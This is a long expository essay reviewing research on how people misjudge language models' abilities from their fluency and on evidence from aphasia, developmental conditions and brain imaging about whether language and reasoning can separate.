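Outside the laboratory, people usually know they are talking to a machine and must decide what to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

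For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model trained on the survey could predict. For example, a right answer about human rights raised people's expectations for related questions, but one about a television comedy did not change what they expected for arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with predicted probabilities of 46 and 32 percent.

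These patterns are sensible, but they sometimes led people to make wrong predictions. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of the time, correctly tracked which position each player held in a football match after several swaps. People who saw this expected the model to solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed.

To find out which models suited people's expectations, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them. If *b* is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly, the score for one question is

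*b* if the model is right, and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong.

The number α sets how much a mistake matters. A person should use the model only when *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which gives a threshold of 50 percent confidence for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 ranked first at the 50 percent threshold, with 0.569, and last at the 99 percent threshold, with 0.379. A plausible reason is that people see more right answers from a more capable model and generalise from them, so they don't expect the mistakes it still makes.

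The reversal is small, since the best model at the strict threshold scored only 0.392. The beliefs in this calculation came from the trained predictor, not directly from participants, and the models are now old. The result is still evidence of a risk that better average performance does not remove, because the risk depends on whether users can guess where a model will fail.

People guess wrong about AI performance partly because they judge difficulty by human standards. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people treat an AI system's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on one that is hard for them, as highly informative about its overall performance. Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that people forecast human performance on problems of varying difficulty fairly accurately, but overestimated an AI system's performance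 on the easier problems and underestimated it on the harder ones, because its results did not fall as problems became harder for humans.

People also expect a machine's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the human and AI partners to be about equally accurate on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. After 16 sets, those who did receive feedback still overrated the more accurate AI partners by about 0.6 points compared with equally accurate people.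 They also assumed that an AI partner's scores on different topics were much more closely linked than a person's.

The participants saw their partner's scores and did not converse with it, so fluency cannot have caused this bias. People seem to assume, before they talk to an AI system, that its abilities are all at a similar level. They may then treat a fluent reply as evidence of its other abilities.

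Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how such expectations carry over from one task to another. They had 240 people use a simulated assistant to detect grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures, and participants learned the correct answer after each of the ten trials in a task. A participant who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, depending on the method of calculation. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory required.

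Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Their assistant's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the next, but participants had no way of knowing that. If real systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others, someone who has seen a system do well at one task should expect somewhat more of it at another. How much more depends on how closely those abilities are related, which an experiment on human beliefs cannot determine.

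### Longer explanations and greater confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the words themselves. Its 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that few participants knew well, and others were trivia.

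In the main comparison, 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, and more confident after short ones than after responses with no explanation. The Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference, were 25 for the first comparison and more than 100 for the second. These values are strong evidence that the effect is real, but they do not measure its size.

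Long explanations did not help participants recognise mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with no explanation, too close to count as a difference. A language model can produce a long justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

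Participants were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure". People can therefore use expressions of doubt to judge an answer, provided that these expressions track the model's accuracy.

The effect of disfluency is less clear. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), an experiment with 56 people, compared a fluent speech agent with a hesitant one and found no significant effect of the hesitations on how humanlike the agent seemed, but a sample of that size would miss all but large effects. Perceived competence clearly affects trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), moving from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 0.72 standard deviations, nearly four times the effect of an equivalent change in warmth. Fluency could therefore increase trust if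 it makes a system seem competent, though this experiment did not test whether it does.

### Evidence about machines and evidence about judges

The Turing test results show that several language models can imitate an ordinary person in a typed conversation well enough that a stranger comparing the model with a real person cannot reliably tell which is which. A fraudster could use that ability even if the model could do nothing else. The imitation also takes more than grammar, since the model has to keep track of the conversation and judge what a person would plausibly not know. But success in small talk provides little evidence of ability in mathematics or planning, because the interrogator did not test either.

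The same results are also evidence of how accurate human judges are. Judges can tell ELIZA from a person most of the time, but their verdicts on better systems vary with slang, spelling and their own ideas about what machines are like. Experience does not seem to correct this. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy.

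In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of finished transcripts and picked the one with a human witness. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78 percent of the time, so the transcripts contained usable clues. People have more clues when they can hear the speakers. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges correctly classified 84 percent of the conversations between a person and a machine, while nine AI judges averaged 45 percent across all the dialogues.

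Judgements of accuracy have a similar gap. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read ordinary explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59 or 60 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The researchers then selected explanations whose wording matched those probabilities, with "I am not sure" on low-probability answers. Participants' ratings of these answers separated right from wrong better, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate.

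## People whose language and reasoning come apart

In most people, speech and reasoning develop together, but brain damage and some developmental conditions can separate them. The linguist Noam Chomsky once wrote that a severe deficit of language would bring a "severe deficit of thought" (quoted in The New York Times, 2024). Researchers can test that prediction by studying people who have lost most of their language. People who speak well but reason poorly are more relevant to judging a fluent machine, but the evidence about them is weaker.

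### Arithmetic and logic in severe aphasia

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia. S.O. and P.R. had left-hemisphere damage from strokes, and S.A. had it from an infection. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. None could put together a new sentence, though P.R. still produced set phrases such as "I can't" and S.A. could write some single words.

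The researchers tested grammar with sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". Both contain the same words, so a person needs grammar to know who died. The men had to match each sentence to one of two pictures, and none did better than guessing.

The arithmetic problems had a similar structure. In 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, the numbers are the same, and only their order determines whether the answer is positive or negative. Brackets work like a clause inside a sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24.

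| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (guessing gives 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Written reversible sentences (guessing gives 50) | 42/100 | 43/100 | 49/100 |
| Naming pictures aloud | 0/60 | 0/60 | 1/60 |
| Matching written words to pictures | 62/66 | 57/66 | 66/66 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
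| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Reversible subtractions | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Reversible divisions | 37/40 | 34/40 | 38/40 |
| Problems with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

The men's scores on the bracket problems were their weakest on the structural tests, but only 7 of their 52 errors came from ignoring the brackets. In another task, they had to write a number between 1 and 2, then a larger one that was still below 2, and so on. This requires applying a rule to its own result, as a speaker does when adding one clause to another. S.A. got all 30 numbers right, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19.

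Two of the men are unlikely to have been calculating with number words in their heads. S.A. understood only 76 percent of small numbers when he heard them, and S.O. only 67 percent when he read them as words. Both understood every number written in digits.

These results separate arithmetic from grammar more clearly than from vocabulary, because all three men still understood many words. They had also learned arithmetic long before they lost their language. Varley and colleagues accept that number words, and perhaps grammar, may help children learn arithmetic.

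Arithmetic is also a practised skill, which someone might retain as a set of routines, so Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, used problems that their patients had to work out from scratch. The two patients, S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a man of 50, both had severe difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

In the first task, the patient saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. Some rules used arithmetic, such as adding 2 to every number, while others rearranged the list or removed repeated items. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from the scores of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. In the second task, the patient chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern. S.A. got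 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

Only the volunteers whose brains Kean and colleagues scanned attempted syllogisms, the classic test of deduction. The patients did not, because syllogisms consist of sentences. The patients' pattern task needs some deduction, but it also involves guessing a rule from examples, so the evidence for deduction without language is weaker than the evidence for finding rules without it. All of this evidence from patients comes from very few people. S.A. and P.R. both appear again in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a study of how people understand events without words.

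### Stroke patients who lost both

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, studied far more patients and concluded that language does support reasoning. They compared 37 left-hemisphere stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. On a test that involved arranging pictures to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35 percent on average and the others 61 percent. The difference was significant after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage.

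Two other tests required less reasoning. For spotting what was missing from a drawing, the averages were 49 and 69 percent, and the difference was not significant after the same adjustments. For matching photographs of faces, they were 81 and 84 percent. Baldo and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. But the contrast between the two picture tests is not strong. By the tests' published norms, 5 of the 37 patients with aphasia were significantly impaired at ordering pictures and 7 at finding the missing part.

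The card-sorting results of people with aphasia are harder to dismiss. The patient must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and hears only "correct" or "incorrect" after each move. The examiner changes the rule from time to time without saying so. Among 81 stroke patients, the 46 with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 out of 6 sorts, compared with 4.4 for the other 35. Scores correlated with the ability to understand speech (0.46), but not significantly with fluency or naming.

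The seven patients who understood least had Wernicke's aphasia or a related form, in which people often speak easily but make little sense. None completed more than one sort. Baldo and colleagues argue that these patients had not simply misunderstood the instructions, because patients could show in the early trials that they knew what to do. The researchers suspect that such people have lost inner speech, the silent talk that helps people keep track of a problem.

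Baldo and colleagues found that patients whose main difficulty was grammar did fairly well on reasoning tests, and they agree that grammar and reasoning are independent. Their findings are therefore compatible with Varley's results from three men who could do arithmetic but could also still match words to pictures. The remaining dispute is about people who have lost the meaning of words as well as grammar. Baldo and colleagues looked for such a person whose reasoning had survived and found none in the card-sorting data. On the picture-ordering test, one patient with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 percent, which is above the average for patients without aphasia, although Baldo and colleagues class it as moderately impaired.

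Critics such as Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, reply that the brain's language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so some strokes will damage both. Adjusting for the amount of damage does not solve this problem, because two strokes of the same size can destroy different areas. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that separate but overlapping networks could explain their results.

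Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, estimated how much of the brain injury in each of 80 patients fell within the language areas and how much within the multiple-demand system, a set of areas that are active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to the multiple-demand system predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation for damage to the language areas was only 0.04. When patients had to list words beginning with a given letter, damage to the language areas predicted lower scores, but damage to the multiple-demand system did not.

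This supports the critics, but the study excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it provides little evidence about the patients on whom Baldo and colleagues base their argument, who understand almost no language.

Brain damage often impairs both language and reasoning. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, about 30 percent of stroke survivors have difficulty with numbers, and earlier studies found the worst difficulties in people with global aphasia, who have lost both speech and comprehension. A doctor therefore has good reason to check the arithmetic of a patient with global aphasia. But this correlation could arise either because reasoning needs language or because the two depend on neighbouring brain tissue. A man who cannot tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", yet gets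 40 out of 40 reversible subtractions right, fits only the second explanation, at least with respect to grammar.

### Growing up with little language

Everyone in these studies had language for decades before losing it, and might have used it to learn how to reason. Deaf children whose parents can hear and do not sign offer a stricter test, because they may spend years with little or no access to any language.

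Fedorenko and colleagues, summarising research on children who lack language, report that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of cause and effect. They also report that the lack of language harms many aspects of cognition and that some kinds of reasoning develop late. These findings count against the view that complex thought is impossible without language, but they are compatible with the view that language helps a child to develop it. Part of the harm may come from not learning what other people could have told them, since language is a main source of knowledge about the world.

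Baldo and colleagues describe a more discouraging case, a woman they call Chelsea. She was born with severe hearing loss and had no treatment, schooling or language until she was 32. Her family communicated with her by pointing and miming. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings. After she got hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding."

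Chelsea's scores on non-verbal tests varied greatly. She was average or better at finding the missing part of a drawing, copying patterns with coloured blocks and assembling puzzles. She consistently scored in the impaired range when arranging pictures into a story, although she solved the first item and finished within the time limit. On Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, she solved every item that needed only a visual match but just 20 percent of those that required reasoning about relations.

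Chelsea's parents, who had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, and two of her sisters scored in the normal range on these tests. Baldo and colleagues argue that a general impairment or a lack of schooling would have lowered all of Chelsea's scores. Their argument is persuasive against a general impairment but less so against a lack of schooling. Chelsea, unlike her parents, had no schooling, and school might give more practice with stories and abstract patterns than with blocks.

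### Fluent speech with impaired reasoning

*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence of the opposite pattern. The study compared people with frontal lobe damage, people with damage further back in the brain and healthy volunteers. The groups did not differ significantly in naming objects or understanding grammar, but those with frontal damage scored lower on reasoning tests.

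In a test of analogy, participants chose which of two sets of numbers followed the same abstract rule as a third set. Healthy volunteers were right 79 percent of the time and people with frontal damage 68 percent. In a test of deduction, the averages were 83 and 72 percent. The gap was widest for questions whose premises did not settle the answer. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, it does not follow that Diane is smarter than Heather. Healthy volunteers got 76 percent of these right, while people with damage to the right frontal lobe got 48 percent, about the same as guessing. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a study of 227 patients, likewise found that scores on a hard version of Raven's matrices were impaired only after frontal damage, and more so when the damage was on the right.

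Together with the aphasia cases, these results complete a double dissociation between language and reasoning. The impairment was more severe in the men with aphasia, who had lost nearly all their grammar, than in the patients with frontal damage, who on average still answered most of the reasoning questions correctly. The patients with frontal damage had also learned to speak while their reasoning was intact. Their cases show that people can remain fluent after losing some of their reasoning ability, but not that anyone could become fluent without good reasoning. A language model has to learn language from scratch, so developmental conditions are a closer comparison.

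Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, is the best-known example. It usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability and particular difficulty with drawing and building things. In the late 1980s the psychologist Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues began to describe teenagers with the syndrome who spoke in elaborate, grammatical sentences. One, with an IQ of 49, drew an elephant that was unrecognisable without its labels, but described the animal vividly, including ears that could "blow in the wind". Fedorenko and colleagues still cite the syndrome as a case in which language is close to typical despite intellectual disability.

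Some researchers dispute that language is spared in Williams syndrome. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues reported in 1997 that, on a grammar test, people with the syndrome, including adults, made errors that much younger children would normally avoid. French speakers with the syndrome were also worse than typical five-year-olds at gender agreement with new nouns. The psychologist Jon Brock reviewed the research in 2007 and found little evidence that grammar in Williams syndrome was any better than non-verbal ability would predict. Only the understanding of single words was relatively good. Language may have seemed spared partly because researchers compared it with drawing, which is unusually poor in people with the syndrome.

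Even if Brock is right that language does not develop independently of reasoning in Williams syndrome, the syndrome limits what a listener can infer from fluency. Typical children speak fluently by about age five, so a teenager who reasons like a seven-year-old can be expected to speak fluently too. A listener who hears well-formed sentences could then conclude that the speaker reasons at least as well as a young child, but not that they can do anything a young child cannot.

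The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli spent many years studying Christopher, a British savant (someone with one exceptional talent alongside a disability) who could read, write or converse in more than 15 languages. He lived in sheltered accommodation because he could not look after himself. On two standard intelligence tests, where the average is 100, he scored 89 and 102 on the verbal parts but 42 and 67 on the non-verbal parts. His talent cannot simply reflect his mental age, because few people with ordinary reasoning ability learn so many languages.

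He had poor hand-eye coordination, which would have lowered his scores on timed non-verbal tests that involve handling objects. Smith and Tsimpli also found that he excelled at vocabulary and word forms, but that his sentences in languages he learned later tended to follow English word order. His extraordinary ability was therefore in one part of formal competence. There is also no large group of people like him in which to check the finding.

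### From single cases to machines

One well-documented person is enough to refute a claim that two abilities can never separate. S.A. could do arithmetic without working grammar, which shows that an adult doesn't need grammar for arithmetic, even if many other patients lose both. Kean and colleagues defend their sample of two on these grounds. They add that milder cases would tell them less, because a patient with some language left might be using it to reason.

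Single cases don't show how often language and reasoning separate, because researchers seek out such people for being unusual. To judge how well a fluent speaker reasons, a listener would need to know what share of poor reasoners are fluent. Cases of aphasia don't provide that figure, though they show that a listener who infers poor reasoning from poor speech will sometimes be badly wrong. Christopher and the patients with frontal damage are fluent but reason poorly, but researchers did not select them in a way that would allow an estimate of how common such people are.

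A separation between language and reasoning in people does not establish one in a machine. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) suggests that the findings of Kean and colleagues may explain why language models learn grammar before knowledge of the world and have trouble with logic. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the patients are not evidence for it. Their abilities separated because an injury destroyed some tissue and spared the rest, in a brain that evolution and years of experience had already organised. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the separation follows from the demands of the two tasks or is an accident of human evolution, and they propose using artificial neural networks to find out.

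## Brain imaging, and the objection that thought is built through language

Cases of aphasia suggest that adults can calculate and infer rules without working grammar, but such cases are rare, and a stroke seldom damages one system alone. Brain imaging lets researchers study healthy people instead. They find the areas a person uses for language, then check whether those areas become more active when the person reasons. Studies have found fairly consistently that the language areas do little during most kinds of reasoning. Researchers disagree much more about what this finding implies, because an adult might reason without using language and still have developed much of that ability by learning a language.

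### How researchers find the language network

Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. The exact position of the language areas varies from person to person, so averaging many brains together blurs those areas with their neighbours. To avoid this, researchers give each participant a short test called a localiser and proceed as follows:

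1. The participant reads sentences and lists of nonwords, such as "blunker", in the scanner.
2. The researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences at each point in the brain. Both tasks require attention and the reading of letters, so the difference mostly reflects word meanings and grammar.
3. They mark the points that respond reliably more to sentences as that person's language areas.
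4. They measure the size of this response again in a part of the scan that they did not use to choose the points, so that chance fluctuations do not inflate it.
5. The participant does other tasks, usually in an easier and a harder version, and the researchers compare the responses at the same points.

If people used their language areas to do arithmetic, harder sums should make those areas more active.

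The areas found this way form the language network, which lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. Kean and colleagues note that researchers can also identify this network without a reading test, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

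### Arithmetic, memory and logic

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, applied the method to part of the left frontal lobe that the surgeon Paul Broca linked to speech in 1861. Forty adults took the localiser test, and 13 to 16 of them did each of six other tasks. Within Broca's area, they found language areas right beside areas with the opposite pattern, which responded more to nonwords, probably because nonwords are harder to remember. The table shows how much more each area responded to the harder version of each of four tasks, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal. Asterisks mark statistically significant increases.

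| Task | Language area, front | Language area, rear | General area, front | General area, rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding larger numbers | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49* | 0.22* |
| Remembering more locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46* | 0.27* |
| Remembering more digits | −0.04 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.32* |
| Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

For comparison, the language areas responded more to sentences than to nonwords, by 0.35 at the front and 0.32 at the rear. Harder sums had no detectable effect on the language areas, although the same sums clearly affected the general areas nearby.

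The rear language area did respond to two of the tasks, almost as strongly as it did to sentences. These were remembering digits and the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a colour word while ignoring the word's meaning. People may say the digits and colour names to themselves, which would engage language, or signal may have spilled over from the neighbouring general area. Although the language network as a whole responds little to such tasks, Fedorenko also reported in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* that one of its areas, in the left middle frontal gyrus, does respond to them.

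To study logic, Kean and colleagues scanned 29 healthy adults, who each did one or more of three tasks. In one task, which the patients with aphasia also did, 17 people worked out rules from lists of numbers. Their language network responded 0.26 percentage points more when they were searching for a rule than when they were applying one they had been given. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 1.55 points by which the network responded more to sentences than to nonwords. The network also responded no more during the search than when people read nonwords.

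In another task, 23 people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One premise might be that if a block is large, it is not yellow. The easier version adds that the block is large and concludes that it is not yellow. The harder version adds that the block is yellow and concludes that it is not large. The wording is similar, so the versions differ mainly in how hard the deduction is. The language network responded strongly to both, as expected for any sentence, but its response did not differ significantly between them (−0.04).

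If the language areas did the same logical work in the easy and hard versions, subtraction would cancel it out, and the experiment could not distinguish that work from ordinary reading. This is less of a concern for the rule-finding result, because the stimuli were lists of numbers and the language network barely responded to them.

### Computer code and other minds

Programming is a useful test because code, like language, has words and a grammar. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) asked programmers to predict the output of short programs. Twenty-four read Python, a text-based language, and 19 read ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. The participants also solved problems that described the same operations in English, so the researchers could separate reading code from doing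 what the code describes.

The language network responded less to code than to the English problems, by 0.98 for Python and 0.99 for ScratchJr. Python still produced a larger response than nonwords did, by 0.78, while ScratchJr did not. English words in the code do not seem to explain Python's larger response, because replacing the names in the programs with Japanese ones made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese. Some part of reading Python may therefore involve the language network, although reading code in general does not seem to require it.

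The network that responded most to code was the multiple demand network, which lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Damage to it predicts a loss of fluid intelligence. Researchers locate it by asking people to remember the positions of four or eight squares in a grid. It responded more to code than to the English problems, by 1.03 for Python and 1.38 for ScratchJr. A separate group (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*. They found that code activated frontal and parietal areas that overlapped with those for logic, and to a lesser degree with those for mathematics, but were distinct from the language network.

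The multiple demand network does not handle all reasoning, however. In the experiments by Kean and colleagues, it responded when people searched for rules but not when deductions became harder. Other frontal and parietal areas responded to the harder deductions.

Thinking about what other people believe activates another set of areas, the theory of mind network, which includes a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people read a short story and work out what a character believes. The network responds strongly to these stories, but not to similar ones that require an inference about a physical representation instead of a belief. It also responds to silent films that require viewers to think about what the characters have in mind, so its response does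 not depend on words.

Some neuroscientists object that language has no network of its own, because stories activate areas all over the brain. Casto and colleagues reply that the language network first works out what the words mean, then passes the result to other areas that build a fuller picture of the people, objects and places involved. Those areas also respond to pictures and films, so they are no more part of the language system than of the visual system. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that there is strong evidence of this transfer for only a few networks, most clearly the one for theory of mind.

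### The argument that language is for communication

Fedorenko and colleagues combine these scans with the evidence from patients to argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. If a kind of thinking needed language, the language network should be active whenever people think that way, and people who lose language should lose that kind of thinking too. They argue that no kind of thinking tested so far meets either condition, though they accept that a future test might find one that does.

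Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is not sufficient for thought, citing people who have intact language but cannot reason normally. These include some people with schizophrenia, which can impair reasoning while sparing language. This half of their case is weaker because it also relies on developmental conditions such as Williams syndrome, where researchers dispute how well language is preserved.

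"Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" concludes that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought, and that its main function is communication. The paper supports this with evidence about how languages are designed. For example, a sentence is easier to produce and understand when words that depend on each other are close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13. If verbs came after their objects but prepositions still came before their nouns, the total would be 22, and few languages use that combination. Across 37 languages, real sentences have shorter total distances than randomly reordered ones. This is good evidence that communication has shaped language, but language could still be important for thought.

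### Watumull's rejoinder

The linguist Jeffrey Watumull defends the older view that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), he accuses Fedorenko and colleagues of never defining "language", "thought" or "communication". The charge is overstated, since they describe thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with that knowledge, and language as what lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words.

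His second objection is that experiments test only how people use language, while the underlying knowledge might remain intact. He points out that some people cannot read but have a normal command of language, so failure at one use does not prove the knowledge is missing. A patient with aphasia might likewise keep a mental grammar that they can no longer use in speech. This could explain the patient evidence, but not why the language network shows little activity when healthy people, who have full use of their grammar, do arithmetic.

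Watumull can answer that question because he defines language very broadly, as an abstract system for combining symbols, which may be words, musical notes or numbers. On this definition, a person doing arithmetic is using language even if the brain areas for understanding sentences are inactive. He also argues that people who report no inner voice may be using language unconsciously, and that no experiment could refute what introspection reveals about language and thought. These arguments defend his theory against the evidence from brain scans, but they also make it hard to test. If thought depends on a hidden system of this kind, how well someone speaks is a poor guide to that system, since a person could have it and be unable to speak.

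### The objection that language builds the mind

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) accept that adult brains have separate networks for language and thinking, but deny that thinking is therefore independent of language. They suggest that the processing of sounds and grammar becomes specialised as people gain experience with language. Two abilities could end up in different areas even if one had helped to build the other. They argue that to find out whether language helped to build thinking, researchers should look at what happens when people's experience of language changes.

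Some of the evidence comes from deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language, who have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Adults who lose language through a stroke do not show pronounced difficulty understanding what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that people need language to learn about other minds, mainly because others use it to say what they are thinking, but can manage without it later. A brain scan of an adult could not detect a contribution that language made only in childhood.

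Laboratory experiments provide more direct tests. Given the same non-verbal experience, people learn a category more easily if it has a name or if its parts are easy to name. Hearing a word also brings to mind a more typical, category-like example, and can help people see an image they would otherwise miss. Interfering with language makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object while ignoring the others. Some people with aphasia have a similar difficulty, for instance in noticing that cherries and bricks have the same colour.

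Lupyan and colleagues attribute these effects to the abstractions that words contain. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words on their own, but children learn one along with the rest of their language. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. A vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions that earlier generations developed, and they are much easier to learn than to reinvent.

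The same explanation applies to machines. A network can better predict text about recipes, feelings and scientific findings if it learns the structure of the world that people are writing about. Lupyan and colleagues therefore argue that a sufficiently powerful learner, given enough language, acquires a compressed model of the world as people see it, including many causal relations. They predict that AI systems trained without language would struggle with the most distinctively human kinds of intelligence, such as reasoning by analogy. Comparing networks trained with and without language on non-verbal versions of such tasks would test this directly.

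### How far the two sides disagree

Kean and colleagues, whose group includes Fedorenko, respond to much of this evidence. They consider most experiments on verbal interference inconclusive. In a typical experiment, people repeat words or syllables while they do another task. If they do worse on that task, the reason might be that they are short of attention, not that they need language. A convincing experiment would show that the verbal distraction does more harm than an equally difficult non-verbal one. Even then, repeating syllables mainly occupies areas that control and perceive speech, which lie outside the language network.

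They accept that language helps people learn, including abstract and logical ideas. But they argue that this does not make language the medium of thought, just as learning a concept from pictures does not mean that people later think about it with their visual system. They also agree that words can make a problem easier by compressing information, although numerals and diagrams can do so too, and nobody yet knows whether language is special in this way. They say their own experiments did not test whether children need language to learn to reason.

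Lupyan and colleagues say that the effects they describe do not imply that people think in language, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Kean and colleagues present strong evidence that adults do most of their reasoning outside the language network, and Lupyan and colleagues present reasonable evidence that language helps to develop some of the abilities involved.

They still disagree about how much language helps and whether anything else could replace it. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the networks for language and reasoning are already separate in young children, which counts against the idea that early thinking depends on language. But the youngest children in whom they report a specialised language network were about four, and most four-year-olds have had years of experience with language. Researchers know little about how the network changes between six months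 and three years, because children that age are hard to scan.

Separate networks can also influence each other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites an experiment that found priming between sentences and arithmetic expressions, meaning that processing one affected how people processed a similarly structured example of the other soon afterwards. The two kinds of structure must therefore have something in common, even if mostly different brain areas process them.

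### Rothschild's argument from language models

In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild treats the development of AI as an experiment on what language contributes to thought. He argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Other systems recognised faces or played board games extremely well, but could not combine knowledge about objects, causes and people's intentions. In a note added in 2026, he wrote that newer systems, including models that learn from video, would deserve discussion but would probably not change his basic argument.

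His explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a video call, takes about 12 million. The video also records the thief's clothes and the colour of the wall, and a system predicting what happens next must find out which details matter, whereas a writer has already selected them. Language therefore makes reasoning across subjects easier to compute, even if it is not the only way to do it.

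Rothschild regards this as compatible with the claim that no tested form of thought requires language. He says a system trained without language would prove him wrong if it could continue videos in ways that require strong reasoning about causes and people, or if it could learn new video games as quickly as a person.

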